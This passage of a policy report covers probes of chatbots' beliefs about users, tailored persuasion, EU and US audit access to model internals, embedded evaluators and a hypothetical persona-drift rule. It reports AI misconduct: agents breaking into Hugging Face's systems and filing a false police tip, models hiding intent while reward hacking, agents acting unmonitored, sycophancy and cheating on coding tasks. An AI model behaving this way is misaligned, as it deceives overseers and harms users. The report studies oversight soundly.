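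These users had done a small audit and found biases the researchers had not expected. The discoveries often reduced the users' trust. But ten participants linked their trust to how accurately the chatbot had identified them. This could mislead people, because a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly can still give bad advice. The study had no separate control group, and most of its participants were students or researchers.

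#### What later work has confirmed

The high accuracy of the original probes is weaker evidence than it seems. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared them with a simple classifier that counts short sequences of characters or words and never sees an activation. It reached 92–98% on the same conversations. The margin that matters is how much of the remaining room a probe covers:

share of the remaining room = (probe's accuracy − text classifier's accuracy) ÷ (1 − text classifier's accuracy)

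On an unfamiliar kind of statement, the text classifier scored 0.49, while one set of probes that detect whether a statement is true scored 0.97. The probes therefore closed 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score. For the user's attributes, the text classifier left almost no gap to close, because the role-played users had been so open about who they were. Garg concludes that the accuracies of the user-attribute probes neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot has an internal picture of the user.

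This criticism doesn't apply to the steering results, which come from changing the model's activations and observing different answers. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) adds some evidence from real conversations. Probes on Gemma and Llama models identified users' demographic groups better than random guessing and better than always choosing the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. Unlike Garg's comparison, neither of these accounts for the words in the conversation.

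Probes may also fail when users don't describe themselves openly. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of how stereotypes shape a model's picture of its user, trained probes on users' introductions. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained similar probes on stated cues and tested them on three models. The probes scored 0.98–0.99 out of 1.0 on text with such cues, but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations.

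Holmov and colleagues' method did better on natural conversations, at 0.66–0.72. It uses the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user to learn a compact summary of the model's beliefs, which researchers can read and rewrite. Those beliefs may be false, but a dashboard built this way would at least measure what the model believes about the user rather than the user's true characteristics.

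### Persuasion fitted to the user

An operator could take the readings that TalkTuner showed users and keep them private. A shop's chatbot might infer that a customer is wealthy and leave out the cheaper option. Three of the Harvard participants worried that advertisers would use their inferred demographics in this way. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, argues that sophisticated deception requires a good understanding of the listener, so a misaligned model that quickly works out who it is talking to would be better able to manipulate that person.

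Researchers have demonstrated parts of what an operator would need. In one example, Holmov and colleagues changed a model's inference about its user's income from middle to low, and its travel recommendations moved towards cheaper options. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method changed the model's stated beliefs about its user to a chosen alternative in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change. The edits were imprecise and changed beliefs about other attributes 37% of the time. The researchers also found that a model's belief about a user's intentions affects whether it refuses a request.

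All of these measurements are of the model's output. None of the studies tests whether a message tailored to a model's internal picture of someone is more likely to change what that person believes or buys. A good test would compare such a message with an untailored one, and with one tailored to a profile that software drew from the text of the person's chats.

The comparison with text is essential because an operator usually has the text already. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built profiles of 18 regular ChatGPT users from their exported chat histories, without reading any activations. The participants judged 215 inferences about themselves and reacted with more curiosity than distress. The inferences they disliked were mostly ones that misrepresented them, or correct ones that they wanted hidden or thought the system didn't need to know.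 They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside applications using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. According to Monteiro and colleagues, OpenAI has already introduced personalised advertisements based on conversations, so companies have a commercial reason to build such profiles with or without help from interpretability research.

Steering a chatbot's activations might help an operator hide its influence from inspectors. An operator can make a chatbot treat a customer as rich by saying so in the system prompt, but steering would leave no text for an inspector to find. Steering would be no better hidden from the customer, who wouldn't see the system prompt either.

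### Does talk of a chatbot's mind mislead people?

The MIT charts describe chatbots with words people normally use about one another, such as "empathetic" and "honest". Randima Fernando, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, thinks that personifying AI makes users easier to exploit and helps companies escape responsibility. *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* (Fernando, 2026) begins with Anthropic's finding that a fear-related pattern became more active as the dose of Tylenol in a prompt increased. Fernando points out that talk of Paris also makes a model's food-related patterns more active, which nobody takes as evidence that the model is hungry.

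He argues that people readily see personality in objects, even in a coffee mug with googly eyes. Companies can exploit this to keep people engaged and make them dependent. People who believe they are talking to a sentient being are easier to manipulate, especially when they are already vulnerable, and may become cut off from family and friends.

Fernando argues that if the public comes to believe AI is conscious, it may accept that AI has welfare, and then that it deserves legal rights. Those rights would also protect the models, data and hardware that companies own, making it harder to hold the companies accountable for harm. He expects competition to give companies a growing incentive to make AI seem sentient. He wants them to stop designing prompts and interfaces that do this, and he wants legislators to rule out legal personhood for AI.

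Each of these steps could fail. People might feel sympathy for a chatbot without wanting it to have rights, and a court could hold a manufacturer liable even if it believed the chatbot had feelings. Fernando describes no case in which a company has escaped liability this way, so this part of the essay is a prediction. His claim about users is easier to test, but he describes no experiment that measures how much mental language increases trust or reliance.

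The MIT experiments don't measure the effect of mental language either. In both, participants without a chart still saw the trait names and definitions, so everyone read words such as "empathetic". The researchers also didn't ask participants in either experiment whom they would hold responsible if the chatbot caused harm. To isolate the effect of mental language, researchers would have to keep the chatbot and the information the same and vary only the wording.

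The Harvard interviews do suggest that a display can make a chatbot seem more human. Six of the 19 participants said that the chatbot's picture of the user partly resembled how people deal with each other, and one found this "very reassuring". This gives some support to Fernando's concern, because that participant was reassured by the resemblance rather than by evidence that the advice was good.

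Someone who studies personas can reply that describing a chatbot's traits is a way to predict its behavior. In the persona selection model, "the Assistant is sycophantic" means that the chatbot will probably agree with users who are wrong, which can be true even if the chatbot feels nothing. Fernando accepts much of this. He describes the patterns for emotion concepts as knobs that help researchers steer models and predict harmful actions, but he objects to treating an active pattern as a feeling.

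This reply works only if the predictions are accurate, and the MIT researchers have not yet shown that their readings predict what independent readers would see in the chatbot's replies. If the readings turn out to be accurate, a company whose own monitor had recorded rising sycophancy might find it harder to avoid blame by claiming that nobody saw the problem coming.

Interface designers could also present the prediction without the mental language. Instead of "sycophantic: 70%", a chart could show how often the chatbot is likely to agree with a false statement, which anyone could check by making false statements to it. Showing some users the first label and others the second would directly test Fernando's claim about trust.

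## What regulators and outside auditors can inspect

Anyone can make false statements to a chatbot and count how often it agrees. Checking the measurements behind a chart of its traits requires access to its activations, which only the developer can provide if the model is closed. The European Commission can now order developers to provide that access. In the United States, most outside access to closed models still depends on the companies' consent.

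### The European power to inspect a model

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model directly if the information it requested from the developer is insufficient, or if a panel of scientific experts issues a formal alert about systemic risk. A developer that refuses access faces a fine.

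The Act is vague about what access means. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, refers to programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. An auditor would learn little about a model's character from source code alone, because that character depends on the weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, is much more specific. Under its Article 2, the Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

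Article 2 doesn't mention activations, but an evaluator who has the weights can compute them. The word "modify" also seems to cover steering. European evaluators could therefore repeat experiments like the one in which Anthropic removed Claude's awareness of being tested.

The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could see which traits the evaluators probed for and know what to fix before the next visit.

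These are the most the Commission can ask for. The access has to suit the purpose of each evaluation, so some evaluations may involve only a programming interface. No developer has to open up its models routinely. If the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market. Before fining a developer, it must give the developer at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings.

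For routine compliance, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signatories commit to bringing in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to giving some evaluators free access after release to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can learn a lot about the model's behaviour from this access, but these commitments don't require developers to share activations.

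### American audits and the White House accord

In 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315 and became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. From January 2028, the largest of these developers must hire an auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. This is closer to a financial audit than to an alignment audit. If a developer promised to run a deception probe before each release, the auditor could check that someone ran it, but might never test whether the probe detects deception.

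The auditor's access could be wider than that. Developers must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever they publish under the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. An auditor might argue that this covers activations when the developer's safety case relies on readings from them, though the developer might answer that its own test reports are enough.

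Public officials may see less than the auditor does. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep each one while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

In July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Two California bills, as they stood in 2025, mainly addressed who may act as an auditor rather than how far into a model an auditor may look. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

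Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes it as a commitment to independent external auditors. OpenAI refers to "independent assessments of our safety controls" in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could probably keep either promise by showing auditors its records, without giving them access to a model's activations.

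### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have promised outsiders more access than American law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Under Anthropic's pledge, evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

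OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. This is good evidence that outsiders with inside access can find faults a developer has missed, though the faults were in the monitoring system, not in a model's character.

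On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on the evaluation, it provides source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. ITPro describes the division of work:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
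| Goodfire | Models during training, to find faults and check their alignment |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its work comes closest to an outside inspection of a model's "mind". It will publish what it finds, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is somewhere between auditor and contractor. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff have six weeks on site for this, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

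Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

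Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's willingness to act without being forced to. But he concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the White House accord without mentioning the pledge.

Even an auditor who mainly wants to study activations benefits from talking to staff. Engineers know which probes the company used in training, and once a model has been trained against a probe, that probe may no longer measure what its name suggests. An auditor who has a checkpoint but can't question staff could easily take the probe's readings at face value.

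#### Who pays, and who counts as independent

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and it already had a partnership with Accenture, announced in December 2025, that includes a shared business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators responded to such arrangements with an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic accepts that standards for funding, access and reporting remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

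A partnership between an evaluator and a developer is a bigger problem than payment for the audit itself, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report could lose much more than the audit fee. In Illinois, too, the developer pays its auditor, but payment can't depend on the result and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. When the European Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts between the expert and the developer over at least the previous 12 months, so a partnership like Accenture's would count against an applicant.

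An unpaid evaluator can still face limits on what it publishes. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. METR also stated that the summary did not assess the model's alignment, so it was not a general finding that the model is safe.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would give embedded evaluators a legal basis. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market is one such tool, and the voluntary programmes have no equivalent.

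### Accountability when nobody can read the reasoning

*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. It opens with the incidents of mid-2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. After such incidents, investigators need to determine whether the system misunderstood its instructions or deliberately worked around a safeguard. The answer determines what needs to be fixed and may also affect how much blame the developer deserves.

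Winter and O'Keefe want advanced models to keep reasoning in text that people can follow. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *The Show Today is Canceled*, they propose that companies agree more formally on a minimum standard of monitorability and advance capabilities only if monitoring remains intact. They credit the companies with trying to keep reasoning readable, but think more aggressive policy may be necessary because capabilities are advancing so much faster than oversight.

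A model's readable reasoning may still be misleading. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has published recommendations for preserving monitorability, accepts that written reasoning may not perfectly reflect a model's internal computations. A standard for readable text would therefore be stronger if auditors could compare the text with the model's activations. Neither source of evidence is certain to last. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

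Redwood Research (2026) makes the more modest proposal that developers regularly report, with outside verification, how far their models' design allows the models to reason or communicate internally instead of in words. A developer could comply even as its models became harder to read, but outsiders would at least find out.

When researchers' access depends on a company's goodwill, the company can withdraw it. Luca Belli co-founded the team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its machine learning, at a time when social media companies were starting to share data with researchers. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) recounts how they later took the access away. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its research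 tool CrowdTangle in 2024. In the EU, by contrast, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data for studying systemic risks.

Belli thinks chatbots are harder to study than social media because only the user and the company see each conversation. Activations are even more private because the user doesn't see them either. Embedded evaluators could lose their access as easily as the social media researchers did, and nobody outside the company could continue their work.

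He also argues that the AI Act and California's SB 53 depend mainly on self-assessment, with companies choosing the methods and defining what counts as harmful. That describes routine compliance fairly, but it omits the Commission's power to examine a model itself. Illinois has also moved some way towards outside checks, with an audit requirement that Cooley (2026) compares to the one in the Digital Services Act.

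As an alternative, Belli describes EU food law, under which legislators define what is safe and national authorities take samples to check. An inspector can test for salmonella the same way at any factory, but no such test exists for a chatbot's character, and trying to write one into law raises several problems.

### A hypothetical rule on persona drift

Suppose a regulator required each developer to report how far its chatbot drifts from its approved persona. The Assistant Axis offers an obvious way to measure this. The developer would take a reference set of conversations in which the chatbot behaved as approved and record the readings along the axis. It would then sample real conversations and calculate

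drift = (m − r) ÷ s

where r is the average reading in the sampled conversation, m is the mean reading in the reference set and s is the standard deviation of the readings in that set. If m is 10 and s is 2, a conversation with a reading of 4 has a drift of 3. The developer would report the share of conversations above some threshold, such as 2.5.

The reference set affects the result as much as the chatbot does. If the developer added more eccentric conversations to the set, raising s to 4 without changing m, the same conversation's drift would fall to 1.5 and the conversation would pass. The choice of layer, language and direction would also matter. An auditor would therefore need white-box access to check how the developer built the measure before they could interpret the reported figure.

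If the developer set the threshold, it could choose one that its product already met. An Illinois-style auditor might then confirm only that the company had followed its own rule. A regulator could set a common threshold, but every model has its own axis, so a drift of 2.5 might be harmless in one model and dangerous in another. It would probably be best to have independent judges rate a sample of replies from each model, so the regulator could set the threshold where harmful replies become noticeably more common. Even then the threshold would be imprecise, because Lu and colleagues found that distance from the Assistant only roughly predicts harmful replies.

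Someone would also have to approve the persona. A government with that power could influence how a chatbot talks about politics or religion, while a developer could approve a persona that flatters its users. Measurements would show almost no drift in the flattering chatbot, because it would be behaving as the developer intended.

The averages can also mislead. A fiction-writing service might report that 8% of conversations exceed the threshold, all because the chatbot is playing villains at users' request. A companionship service might report 1%, all from distressed users whose delusions the chatbot had begun to affirm. The fiction service would look eight times worse. A chatbot could also do harm without drifting, for example by cheating on a programming task while still sounding like a polite and helpful assistant.

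#### Training the model to pass

Once a reading of a model's internals affects whether a company may sell the model, the company has a reason to improve the reading. It could do this by making the model behave better, but it could also end up with a model whose readings improve while its behavior stays the same. An auditor might not be able to tell from the reported figure which had happened. The second outcome could occur without any intention to cheat, if engineers kept choosing whichever version scored best.

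*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers normally reward only a model's final answer, so its written reasoning and activations can both contain signs of misbehaviour that the answer conceals. Rewarding the reasoning or activations directly makes them less reliable as evidence. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz discusses a 2025 OpenAI study in which models trained under direct pressure on their written reasoning learned to hide their intent and continued to exploit their rewards. Earlier work on activations also found that long training against a probe can degrade the probe.

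A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring developers to disclose whether they had used the reading in training or to choose between model versions. Auditors could keep some of their tests confidential and compare the readings with independent ratings of the model's replies. If measured drift fell but the ratings did not improve, the auditor would have reason to distrust the measure. The rule would be safest if a high reading led to an investigation and a low one gave the developer no benefit.

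### The security cost of letting people in

White-box access creates more places where a model's weights can leak. If a developer sent copies to five outside laboratories, and each had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The 1% is invented, but any leak would be serious because the developer could not recall the leaked copies.

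Findings can also leak, and they are much easier to carry than a model's weights. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the weaknesses in its monitoring. Someone who obtained a report like that before the company fixed the problems could use parts of it without the weights, though a list of directions in the model's activations would be less useful without them. Companies also worry that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals.

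The usual solution is for auditors to work at the developer's site. During OpenAI's summer pilot, staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the premises. The November programme also uses a secure on-site environment, with rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. Illinois auditors must follow the developer's security protocols, and experts working for the Commission must maintain their own. On-site work should add much less risk than sending the model out, because it creates no new copy of the weights and adds only a few people to the many employees who already have access.

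These precautions also give the developer more control over the audit. An escort can see whom the evaluators talk to, and a company device could record every file they open. In the summer pilot, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it removed. They expect greater transparency in future evaluations.

The Commission's power to switch off logging would give evaluators more privacy, but the logs might help trace a leak. An independent body could hold the logs instead and open them only if someone had reason to suspect a breach. The developer could redact dangerous details from the published report while a regulator with suitable security read the full version. Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to read the unredacted report.
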